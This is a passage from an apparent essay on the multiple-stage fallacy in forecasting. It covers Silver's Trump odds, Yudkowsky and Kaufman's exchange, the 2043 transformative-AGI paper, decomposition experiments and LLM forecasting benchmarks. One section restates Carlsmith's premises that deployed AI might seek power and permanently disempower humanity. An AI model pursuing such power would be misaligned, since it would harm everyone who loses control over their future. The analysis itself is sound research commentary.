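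Silver raised his estimate slowly as the campaign went on. In early January 2016, after Trump had survived the first stage and most of the second, Silver still put Trump's chances at only 12 or 13 percent (Morris 2016, in Fortune). Silver had already stopped following his own formula, which would have given 6 percent for the four remaining stages at 50 percent each. By late March, Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed four stages. The formula then gave him a 25 percent chance, while prediction markets gave him about 75 percent.

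A single result can't show how wrong the 2 percent estimate was, since events with that probability happen one time in 50. In a May 2016 article excerpted in MetaFilter's *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), Silver wrote that 2 or 5 percent had been too low and that 10 or 15 percent would have been entirely appropriate. For a total of 10 to 15 percent, the six stages would have to average 68 to 73 percent. An error of about 20 points might not look alarming at any one stage, but across all six it made the total six to ten times too low.

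Multiplication may not have caused Silver's low estimate for Trump, though, since a forecaster who discounts the polls will get a low answer by any method. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, wrote that the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time and that Silver had gone beyond them. He agreed with Silver's admission that the early forecasts were not based on a real statistical model.

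### What Yudkowsky thought had gone wrong

Yudkowsky blamed three habits: forecasters fail to condition fully on the earlier stages, are reluctant to assign probabilities near 100 percent, and ignore alternative routes. Jeff Kaufman (2016) quoted the list in full in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* and then disputed it.

Yudkowsky attributed Silver's mistake mainly to failing to condition each stage on the earlier ones. Silver should have asked how a Trump who had already won four stages would do in the fifth. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead imagined the Trump of August 2015 collecting delegates. He thought even forecasters who know the rule find it hard to follow, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprise than when they see one happen.

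An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Trump is a passing fad, with a 40 percent chance of surviving each stage, and a 10 percent chance that he is a real contender, with a 90 percent chance of surviving each stage. His chance of surviving the first stage is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 45 percent. Each stage he survives makes it more likely that he is a contender, so his chances at the six stages are 45, 50, 58, 68, 77 and 83 percent. These multiply to 5.7 percent. A forecaster who leaves every stage at 45 percent gets 0.8 percent, about a seventh of the right answer. Once Trump has survived four stages, the correct chance of surviving the last two is 64 percent, much closer to the markets' estimate than to 25 percent.

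The reluctance to go near 100 percent matters more as the list gets longer. A dialogue on LessWrong between two invented characters, Simplicia and Doomimir, has a good example. Doomimir, the pessimist, argues that perhaps two dozen things will change when AIs go from weaker than humans to stronger, and that people won't get all of them right on the first try. Simplicia replies that this sounds like the multiple-stage fallacy, which Doomimir himself has mocked. She imagines a proposition whose true probability is 90 percent. Somebody who wants it to look unlikely splits it into 24 parts and invites the listener to put a number on each. A listener who says 95 percent every time, which feels generous, ends up with

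0.95^24 = 0.29

The listener would have to assign 99.6 percent to every step to get back to 90 percent overall, and few people are comfortable being that confident about anything uncertain.

Simplicia adds that the same trick could have "proved" image generators impossible, since they must get hands, birds, colours and composition right. This comparison is weaker than her arithmetic because, as a reader pointed out, nobody got image generators right on the first try. Developers improved the bad early ones over many attempts, which Doomimir says they won't be able to do with a dangerous AI.

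Forecasters can guard against this effect by checking that splitting a step leaves the total unchanged. If they give a step 60 percent and then divide it into two equally likely parts, they should give each part about 77 percent. Yudkowsky noted that a motivated sceptic has a reason to keep adding stages, and a sceptic who skips this check can push the total as low as they like.

Alternative routes make a listed step unnecessary, as when a neighbour lends the family a boat. Yudkowsky didn't think they had mattered much in Silver's case, but said he had often seen forecasters overlook them. He concluded that the method was doomed and that people should stop using it.

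### Is it really a fallacy?

Kaufman had a personal reason to answer, because Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

Kaufman replied that he had conditioned every probability on the earlier steps going well. For example, he gave little weight to the worry that simulating a revived brain would cost too much, because a world able to scan one would probably have very cheap computers. He had also considered other routes, such as reviving the frozen body itself, but gave that less than a 0.1 percent chance because the chemicals that protect the tissue are so toxic. He wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before calculating how high the probability would have to be for him to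 sign up, so he was not motivated to reach a low answer.

He did admit that his first attempt had gone wrong in the way Yudkowsky described, because it had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failure. He fixed this in the second version. He also agreed that it is really hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

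Kaufman's broader point was that Yudkowsky had declared a fallacy based on two examples, one of which was about the far future and could not be checked yet. Businesses routinely multiply the rates at each stage to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product. Kaufman said these estimates do pretty well, and far better than guessing the final rate directly.

He is right that two examples are too few. But the business case flatters the method. A shop can count how many people put something in their basket and what share of those people paid. The second number comes only from people who passed the previous stage, so the data do the conditioning automatically. Nobody can count how often chip production expands in worlds that already have cheap AGI. Forecasters have to imagine those worlds, and that is where Yudkowsky expected them to go wrong. (Experiments on whether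 breaking questions into parts helps forecasters are a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

One reply to the LessWrong dialogue joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. According to the reply, the real mistakes are treating optional stages as required and conditioning badly, and too many people had remembered the fallacy's name but skipped the explanation. Another reader imagined a jar of jelly beans that are all the same colour, with red, green and blue equally likely. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans in a row is 1/3. Someone who multiplies 1/3 by itself 100 times gets practically zero because they ignore that if the first bean is blue, the rest must be too.

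The charge that an estimate "commits the multiple-stage fallacy" seems to be an objection only if the critic points to a step that isn't needed or to a probability that should be higher once the earlier steps have happened.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Apart from the 2043 paper, the best-known use of the method on AI is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith, who also estimated the brain's computing power, considered systems that outdo the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion, and that make plans and understand their strategic situation. He gave each premise in his argument a probability, assuming the previous ones were true.

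| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power | 40% |
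| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, thought even this far too low. He argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) that people who want to look reasonably uncertain give each premise a probability near 50 percent. The total then depends mostly on the number of premises, n, and tends towards 1 in 2^n, which is about 1.5 percent for six premises and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith had also given a shorter version with three premises, and his 5 percent lies between the two figures. Soares worried that Carlsmith's report was mostly an exercise in the multiple-stage fallacy.

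Carlsmith's figures don't fit this explanation very well. If the number of premises had determined the answer, his three-premise version should have given a much higher figure than his six-premise one, but both gave about 5 percent. But he may have had the first answer in mind when he wrote the second.

Soares also tested the effect on himself. For the three-premise version, he gave 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. He guessed that six premises would give him a lower number, quickly chose 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, and got 69 percent. This is slight evidence that more steps lower the answer even for someone watching for the effect, although some of the gap may come from his rounding to the nearest 5 percent. The result also shows that multiplying six steps doesn't force a low answer. Soares and Carlsmith used the same list and got totals that differ by a factor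 of nearly 14, because they disagree about AI.

Carlsmith replied that some claims really do require many things to happen, such as the prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone judging that claim should multiply the probabilities of its parts. But a forecaster should divide an argument where it naturally divides, and if one hidden factor affects several stages, that factor should be a stage itself. For Trump's nomination, the forecaster would first estimate how likely he was to be a really effective campaigner, then allow for the chance that he might win without being one. The example of the fad and the contender above does this.

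He was less sure that his own premises had such a factor. How hard it is to make AI safe has no obvious connection with how soon AI arrives. The best candidate he could think of was that "Eliezer is right about stuff". If one surprising premise turned out to be true, that would be a reason to trust what the people who predicted it say about the others.

*Multiple stages of fallacy*, a LessWrong post from June 2023, argues that conditioning is the central problem, and that critics pay too little attention to it and too much to alternative routes. A trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing on Thursday, even if they had a separate reason each day and still can't see what was wrong with any of them. Similarly, a forecaster who imagines having been wrong about three stages should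 move their estimate for the next stage towards the views of the people who would have been right, even without knowing why those people were right. The post also found that reviewers of Carlsmith's report who gave one premise a high probability tended to give other premises high probabilities too, though it advises putting almost no trust in such a small sample.

The trader's lesson applies directly to the 2043 paper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give only a 3.8 percent chance that the algorithm, learning and cost steps all succeed. If all three did succeed, more optimistic forecasters would have been right on the three questions where they disagree most with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who should then move towards the optimists' estimates for robots and chips too. If that raised the probability of each of those two steps to 90 percent, the overall estimate would rise from 0.4 to 1.2 percent.

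A commenter on the post illustrated its argument with numbers and cited the 2043 paper as an example of the error. The commenter supposed that a very good forecaster has a 90 percent chance of not underestimating the first stage, and that the chance falls to 80, 70, 60, 55 and 50 percent for the next five as the number of conditions grows. The chance of not underestimating any of the six is then only 8 percent. But this calculation is itself a multi-stage estimate, and it makes the same error. Someone who conditions well at one stage will probably condition well at the next, so the 8 percent is too low. Overestimating one stage can also offset underestimating another.

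### When a list pushes the answer up

The opposite mistake is to list many ways in which something could happen, be a little generous with each, and end up almost certain. If there are n independent routes, each with probability p, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If ten independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. If all ten instead depend on a single breakthrough with a 20 percent chance, and each independently works half the time once the breakthrough has happened, each route still has a 10 percent chance overall. But none can work without the breakthrough, so the chance that at least one works is just under 20 percent. Ngo's calculation for rerailment also treats its events as independent, so it is open to the same objection.

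A post on the Effective Altruism Forum calls this a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. According to the post, people rarely write out the sum. They say that the case for something is "disjunctive", meaning that it could be true in many ways, and leave the listener to imagine a large number. That makes the error harder to catch than the one in the 2043 paper, where anyone can inspect all ten figures.

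Soares found the same problem in a version of Carlsmith's argument that asked how likely humanity is to avoid catastrophe. Humanity avoids it if any one of the six premises is false, so six coin flips give a 63 in 64 chance of safety. The 95 percent chance of safety was therefore no comfort to Soares, since it was the same 5 percent turned round. He suggested also writing a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive. His example was at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes safety seriously. At 50, 75 and 60 percent, these give only a 22.5 percent chance of survival. (He was illustrating the form, and these weren't his own numbers.)

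Carlsmith found this helpful but said everything depends on whether survival needs all three. For instance, a mediocre research culture might solve an easy problem.

Soares's exercise, applied to the 2043 forecast, shows why some multiplication is justified. Suppose the world will miss transformative AGI only if AI fails to speed up its own development, robots stay clumsy, and chips stay scarce. At 70 percent each, the chance of missing it is 34 percent, and the chance of getting it is 66 percent. But this list is wrong, because clumsy robots alone would leave most physical work to people. If transformative AGI must be able to do nearly all valuable work, success requires several things at once, so the lack of any one prevents it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are therefore right to multiply some probabilities, and the dispute is over how many separate factors there are and how large each should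 be.

### Did Allyn-Feuer and Sanders avoid the errors?

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* addresses this objection in a passage headed "Is our framework a trick?" It grants that a product of ten probabilities is almost bound to be low. It mentions Silver's mistake and names two errors to watch for, overlooking parallel paths and accidentally using unconditional probabilities, but denies making either. It doesn't list the reluctance to give high probabilities as an error.

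As a check on this, they also make an estimate for 2100, dropping the learning step and giving the other nine between 75 and 99 percent, which produces the 41 percent mentioned earlier. They offer this as proof that the framework can produce a high number and isn't a "rhetorical mugging". It does show that they are willing to write 95 or 99 percent when they believe it. But with nine steps, even an average of 91 percent comes to less than even odds. Someone who is 80 percent sure of transformative AGI by 2100 would have to average almost 98 percent for each step.

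The check doesn't support another of their arguments, that readers who try their own numbers will struggle to get above 10 percent. Anyone who gives each of ten steps at most 80 percent will end up below 11 percent whatever the question is, so this difficulty is poor evidence about AGI.

The robot step allows for a parallel path, since under its full title the step is met if somebody invents cheap and capable robot bodies "or robot bodies are not necessary". But the 60 percent estimate covers only the chance of getting the robots. Someone who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that robots aren't needed should give the step 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60, or 70 percent.

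The paper handles conditioning well in some steps but omits it in others. The best example of good conditioning is in the chip and power step. The paper estimates a 51 percent chance of enough chips and a 57 percent chance of enough electricity. Multiplying these would give 29 percent, but an AGI that needs few chips also needs little power, so the paper matches the two case by case and gets 46 percent. It then fails to exclude the cases that the cost step had already ruled out.

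The pandemic estimate is careful too. They start from an 18 percent chance of a natural pandemic as bad as the Spanish flu within 20 years, but put the chance that one delays transformative AGI past 2043 at only 5 percent, partly because advanced AI would help with vaccines and other defences. For engineered pandemics, they start from about 3 percent and raise that to 5 percent, because AI would also help people who want to cause one.

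The forecasters say that progress towards AGI substantially raises the risk of war, but their estimate barely rises to reflect this. Before taking AGI into account, they lean towards perhaps 30 percent for an invasion of Taiwan and 10 percent for a global war. If those are independent, the chance of at least one is 37 percent, and their final figure is 40 percent. They don't adjust the risk of a depression for AGI. For a world on track for transformative AGI, they use the historical rate of one in 200 years, or 0.5 percent a year. Grunewald thought a severe depression should be much less likely in a world where AI was already automating a fifth of today's work.

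The lapse with the largest effect is probably in the cost step. The algorithm step already assumes a realistic amount of computing, so if it succeeds, gigantic computing requirements should be less likely. Yet the cost step gives a 40 percent chance that AGI needs at least 10^22 FLOPS, equivalent to ten million H100s, for a single artificial worker. Removing those cases and keeping the rest in proportion raises the step from 16 to 26 percent and the total from 0.4 to 0.65 percent.

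For readers who think some steps are strongly correlated, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest keeping the least likely one and setting the others to 100 percent. The most generous version treats the five technology steps as one group and the five derailments as another, which gives 0.16 × 0.70, or 11 percent. So with the cost step at 16 percent, even perfect correlation within each group barely brings the estimate into the judges' range. If the cost step is above 50 percent, as the prices of AI work in 2026 suggest, the least likely technology step is learning, at 40 percent, and the result is 28 percent. Correlation that strong isn't realistic, since better software doesn't build robot factories, but the gap between 0.4 and 28 percent is a fair measure of how much the answer depends on the conditioning.

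## Does breaking a forecast into steps make it more accurate?

People tend to overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge the chain as a whole. For *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between a bet on one event and a bet on a series of events. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes one of the choices. The first bet wins if you draw a red marble from a bag that is half red. The second wins if you draw a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is 48 percent (0.9^7), compared with 50 percent for the first.

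They made the opposite mistake when one success was enough to win. In one bet, people had to draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10 percent of the marbles are red. This bet wins 1 − 0.9^7, or 52 percent, of the time, but most people preferred the 50 percent bet. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the probability of a single draw and don't adjust it enough.

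They thought this made planners too optimistic, since a project such as launching a new product succeeds only if a series of things go right. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman similarly argues that writing the steps out makes forecasters think each one through and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long projects will take. This is the best psychological argument for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's method. Someone who gives transformative AGI by 2043 a 30 percent chance without listing what it requires may be making the marble mistake.

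Experts forecasting real events make this mistake too. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that both this break and a Soviet invasion of Poland would happen. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, even though adding a requirement can't make an outcome more likely.

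Knowing more about the individual events may not help much. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) found that when people had more experience of the separate events, their estimates for combinations followed the true probabilities more closely but were still too high. But the size of the error probably varies. In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) compared repeated events with one-off events, and causally linked events with unlinked ones, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations.

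### Chains and lists

Splitting an outcome into parts can also distort a forecast. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. For example, people tend to judge "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" more likely than "death from an accident", although the two mean the same thing. Spelling out what a possibility includes raises its judged probability, and spelling out the alternatives lowers it. When people judge several parts separately, their probabilities therefore tend to add up to more than the probability they give the whole, an effect called subadditivity.

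The marble mistake applies to a chain of steps that must all succeed. People who judge the whole chain at once overestimate its probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the steps lowers the estimate. Subadditivity applies to a list of alternatives, any one of which is enough, and naming them raises the total estimate.

The 2043 forecast has both structures, since its ten steps form a chain of requirements and the last five also list things that could go wrong. Naming all five probably makes derailment seem more likely than simply asking whether anything will derail progress. The algorithm step may have a similar effect. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe AI's failures at walking, driving and reading scans in detail, but say much less about how someone might find the missing algorithms. Support theory predicts that this will make success seem less likely. The theory also gives a psychological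 basis for Ngo's complaint that the paper counts events that could slow AI down but not those that could speed it up.

When a list raises the total, the higher figure may be right, because people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen when they judge the events together, as they did with the seven draws from the 10 percent bag. Spelling out the draws corrects that mistake because the exact probability of each draw is known. The probability of each derailment is a guess, and naming the derailment may inflate it. So these experiments show which way a list moves the estimate, but not whether it makes the estimate more accurate.

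Naming the five derailments could have inflated their probabilities, but the effect on this forecast would be modest. If each probability were 1.5 times what it should be, correcting all five would raise the chance of avoiding every derailment from 38 to 54 percent, and the overall estimate from 0.4 to 0.57 percent.

### Experiments with quantities

Most of the classic experiments on whether splitting an estimate improves accuracy are about quantities, not probabilities. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested 151 students at the Wharton School. Some estimated directly how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Others estimated the population, the share of people who smoked, how much each smoker used, how many cigarettes make a pound, and so on, and the researchers did the arithmetic.

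The researchers measured error as a ratio, so an answer that is twice or half the true value has an error of 2. In three groups of students, splitting the tobacco question reduced the median error from 103 to 2.1, from 18 to 7.4, and from 9 to 5.7. In 13 comparisons across five questions, the split version did worse only once, by a small amount. Splitting helped most with the questions students knew least about, and made almost no difference to their estimates of the number of American families, which were already close.

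Later results were less favorable to breaking an estimate into steps. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong gave ten questions to 280 people recruited through advertisements in a student newspaper.

| Quantity | True value | Error, direct estimate | Error, estimate in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
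| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
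| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

Splitting an estimate into parts reduced the error for five of the six very large numbers, though not always by much, and increased it for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong argue that people have little feel for numbers in the millions and do better when the parts let them avoid such numbers. But splitting helps only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. People had to estimate the population of the United States to work out the number of Argentine immigrants, and their median estimate of the population was wrong by a factor of about two.

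Some inputs to the 2043 forecast, such as the number of robots needed to do a tenth of the world's work, are the kind of quantity that can be estimated more accurately by splitting it into parts. The forecast also multiplies several factors to estimate the brain's computing power, but the factors for the complexity and timing of neurons are at least as hard to estimate as the computing power itself, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit.

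MacGregor and Armstrong mention that a number can also be extreme because it is tiny, such as an American's chance of dying of botulism next year, which they put at one in 100 million. A final probability somewhere between 0.4 and 45 percent isn't extreme in that sense, so their results give little reason to expect the ten-step product to be more accurate than a direct estimate.

They also warn about errors that are all in the same direction. If two parts are each 20 percent too high, the product is 44 percent too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If each of ten parts is typically wrong by a factor of 1.2 in a random direction, many of the errors cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.8. If all ten errors are in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 1.2^10, or about 6.2. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*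 gives a formula for how random errors in the parts affect the combined probability, but the main worry about the 2043 forecast is that its probabilities are all too low. Raising each of the ten probabilities by a fifth, with a cap of 100 percent, changes the forecast from 0.4 to 1.9 percent.

### Tests on probabilities

The closest test of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's method is *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988). The researchers had 36 people forecast real events, including compound ones. They compared the probabilities people gave directly for the compound events with ones calculated from the same people's separate and conditional probabilities. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated, so events given a 70 percent chance, for example, came no closer to happening 70 percent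 of the time. They were also no better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't. The researchers concluded that people may do just as well judging a complex event as a whole.

This counts against the idea that multiplying probabilities is more accurate because it is more rigorous. But the study is small, and its finding of no improvement doesn't show that multiplying makes forecasts less accurate.

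More recent tests use language models, which can answer hundreds of questions cheaply. Researchers usually grade the models by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

In *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasting, the models tested did significantly worse on questions that combined events. The human forecasters had not answered those questions, so the researchers calculated answers from the humans' single-event forecasts, treating the events as independent. With these questions included, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) scored 0.076 and the best model scored 0.130, where lower is better. This suggests that even crude multiplication does little harm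 when the chain is very short. It doesn't show that multiplying beats a direct answer, because the superforecasters were also better at single events.

Simply telling a model to split a question up doesn't seem to help. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 37 additions to a basic prompt on four models and 100 questions. Prompts to decompose the event, or to build the answer up from rough estimates, worsened the Brier score by 0.007 and 0.008, too little to distinguish from chance. A prompt to use Bayesian reasoning, updating probabilities on evidence, worsened it by 0.030, which was statistically significant. That prompt also moved forecasts further from 50 percent than any other. But many of the questions were hard to split into useful steps, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher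 temperature a week later.

Breaking a question into subquestions to guide research has done better. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions about events in late 2025. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results before giving a final probability. Using subquestions improved Gemini's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132 and gave a better score in 94 percent of statistical resamplings. The research on the subquestions was two days more recent, which may have helped a little.

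The gain came from better calibration. With the subquestions, the model was slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, but its probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely. It didn't have to multiply the subforecasts together, and could use, discount or ignore any of them. The result is therefore decent evidence that thinking about the parts of a question improves a forecast, but almost no evidence that calculating the answer from them does.

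The answers to many natural subquestions can't be multiplied together to get a forecast. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to break a question into factual components, using the example of whether a company will go bankrupt. The components include the company's revenue and the state of the wider market. These make bankruptcy more or less likely, but they aren't steps that must happen first. Christiano thinks the same is true of war and chip supply in the 2043 forecast.

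### Trees with two branches

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction methods, has tested a form of decomposition called a conditional tree, in which forecasters estimate the probability of the final outcome both if an earlier event happens and if it doesn't. The ten-step product treats the second probability as zero at every step.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the extinction risk. A question counted as more informative if the forecasters expected its answer to change their view of extinction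 more, after allowing for how likely each answer was. By this measure, the questions due to resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

This doesn't yet measure accuracy, since nobody can score a forecast about 2100, and it involved only eight forecasters. But McCaslin and colleagues propose to check, once the questions begin to resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as much as they had predicted. That would directly test Yudkowsky's claim that people update less on an imagined surprise than on a real one. It would therefore also test whether anyone can supply the conditional probabilities that a ten-step estimate needs.

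A forecaster can also make both a direct estimate and a step-by-step one, then combine them. MacGregor and Armstrong mention an earlier experiment in which people who had estimated a quantity by two methods tended to settle on a value between the two. For the 2043 question, the combined estimate depends heavily on the type of average. If a forecaster's direct estimate is 20 percent and multiplying the steps gives 0.4 percent, the ordinary average is about 10 percent and the geometric mean is just under 3 percent.

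### Where past cases supply the rates

Multiplication is at its best where somebody has counted what happened at each stage. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a US trade group, published success rates for drugs in clinical trials from 2011 to 2020. About 52 percent of drugs moved from the first phase of trials to the second, 29 percent from the second to the third, and 58 percent from the third to an application for approval. Regulators approved 91 percent of the applications. Out of 1,000 drugs entering the first phase, about 520 would reach the second phase, 150 the third and 87 an application, and 79 would reach the market. In fractions:

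520/1000 × 150/520 × 87/150 × 79/87 = 79/1000

Every number in the middle cancels, so the answer is right however strongly success in one phase depends on success in another. Kaufman's example of multiplying the rates in a sales funnel works for the same reason, and it would still work with 20 stages instead of four.

The forecaster still has to choose the right set of past cases. The overall success rate was about 5 percent for cancer drugs and about 24 percent for blood disorder drugs, so the 7.9 percent rate for all drugs would be a poor forecast for either. For transformative AGI, there is no set of past cases to choose from.

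Historical frequencies exist for only three of the ten steps in the 2043 forecast: avoiding delays from war, pandemics and depression. The probabilities for these three multiply to 60 percent, while the other seven multiply to 0.67 percent, so the steps with historical data lower the forecast much less than the rest. Even for those three, the data show only how often such disasters happen, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to guess how often one would delay AGI past the deadline.

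### Does a tournament record help?

There are no past cases to support the numbers, so the remaining evidence for them is the forecaster's own record. The questions Sanders listed from the SciCast technology tournament were about single events at most a few years away.

A forecaster with a good record on such questions can still make a small error that becomes large when many estimates are multiplied. Suppose a forecaster says 63 percent whenever the true probability is 70 percent. The expected Brier score is then 0.2149 instead of the best possible 0.21, a difference that would hardly show in a tournament. But if a forecaster's estimates are 10 percent too low at each of ten steps, their product is only 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, of the correct probability.

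Tournaments also rarely test the hardest part, judging a later step in a world where several unlikely things have already happened. Organisers can score a forecast of the form "if A, then B" only if A happens. If Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made many forecasts like this one, and were right to give the first three steps a 3.8 percent chance, their estimates for robots and chips would go unscored 96 percent of the time. SciCast let people forecast one question assuming a particular answer to another, but none of the examples Sanders gave Christiano was of that kind.

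Sanders said that the ten step probabilities were quite uncertain and that this uncertainty makes their product small. He thought Christiano was taking the more confident position by treating AGI algorithms and rapid self-improvement as very likely. Christiano was willing to believe that Sanders's judgements were better calibrated than his own on average, but remained sceptical of breaking a forecast into steps in this way.

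Those two views are compatible because Sanders's record is evidence about him rather than about the method being objected to. A large collection of old multi-step forecasts with known outcomes would test the method better. In 2016, Kaufman asked his readers for more examples, successful or not.

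## How much depends on the definition?

Part of the gap between 0.4 percent and the judges' 10 to 45 percent may come from people forecasting different things. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the probability that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less, and will already be doing it at scale. Many people who talk about AGI mean something much easier to achieve.

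The contest described AI that "can" be trained to do nearly all tasks, which seems to require only ability. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also require deployment, because the contest was interested in threats to humanity's existence. They reason that AI could pose such a threat in two ways. An AI could do one extraordinary thing, such as designing a lethal virus, in which case its hourly cost and its skill at other jobs would hardly matter. Or AIs could do ordinary work in such numbers that they displace people, which would require them to be cheap and plentiful. The pair assumed that the organisers were worried about displacement.

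Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set the $25 limit well above what most of the world's workers earn. They didn't want to win the argument on a technicality about cost, and they thought twenty years of economic growth might make $25 a much more common wage. A literal reading of "human cost" could set a far lower limit. If AGI had to undercut someone who earns $2.50 an hour, their own distributions would lower the probability of the cost step from 16 to about 6 percent, and the total to 0.15 percent.

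None of the following would count as transformative AGI on its own:

- self-driving cars, trucks and tractors that are safer than human drivers and replace all of them
- robots that run warehouses and shops with almost no staff
- language models that read, write and translate as well as human experts
- AGIs as intelligent as people, which advise governments and write best-selling books and well-cited scientific papers, but take enormous computing power to train and run
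- robots that can do most physical work but cost more than low-paid workers
- a clear trend towards cheap and capable AGI that has not yet transformed the world

They add that AI able to do half of all valuable work cheaply would not qualify either. This is a very demanding standard, and many people would call the fourth item on the list AGI.

### AGI at any price

One commenter objected that an expensive superhuman AGI could cause a catastrophe, which was what the contest's organisers cared about. Such an AGI wouldn't need to cost less than $25 an hour, and it could manage without robots. The commenter therefore dropped the cost and robot steps and kept the paper's other numbers. The five derailment steps together contribute 0.377, so the estimate becomes

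0.60 × 0.40 × 0.46 × 0.377 = 0.042

or about 4 percent. A few expensive AGIs might not need a massive expansion of chip production either. Without that step, the estimate is

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.377 = 0.090

or 9 percent.

Dropping the cost step is a little generous. At the paper's 2023 prices, enough chips to match one brain would cost about $2 billion to $22 billion a year. A large technology company could pay that, but the pair think AGI may need far more computing than a brain. If chips become 10 to 100 times more cost-effective, $22 billion a year would cover 70 to 80 percent of the cases in their distribution, and the 9 percent estimate would fall to 6 or 7 percent.

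On the other hand, the commenter kept the learning step, though there is little reason to include it. Its 40 percent is the chance that AIs can learn nearly every human job in time, but an AI doesn't have to learn to be a chef or a swimming instructor to design a virus. Without the learning step, the estimate rises to 23 percent. The table uses the paper's own probabilities throughout.

| What must exist by 2043 | Steps dropped | Estimate |
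|---|---|---|
| Transformative AGI as the paper defines it | None | 0.4% |
| The same, but not yet in large numbers | Chips and power | 0.9% |
| Cheap AGI without robots, not yet in large numbers | Chips and power, robots | 1.4% |
| AGI at any price, without robots, in large numbers | Cost, robots | 4.2% |
| AGI at any price, without robots, in small numbers | Cost, robots, chips and power | 9.0% |
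| The same, but able to do fewer jobs | Cost, robots, chips and power, learning | 23% |

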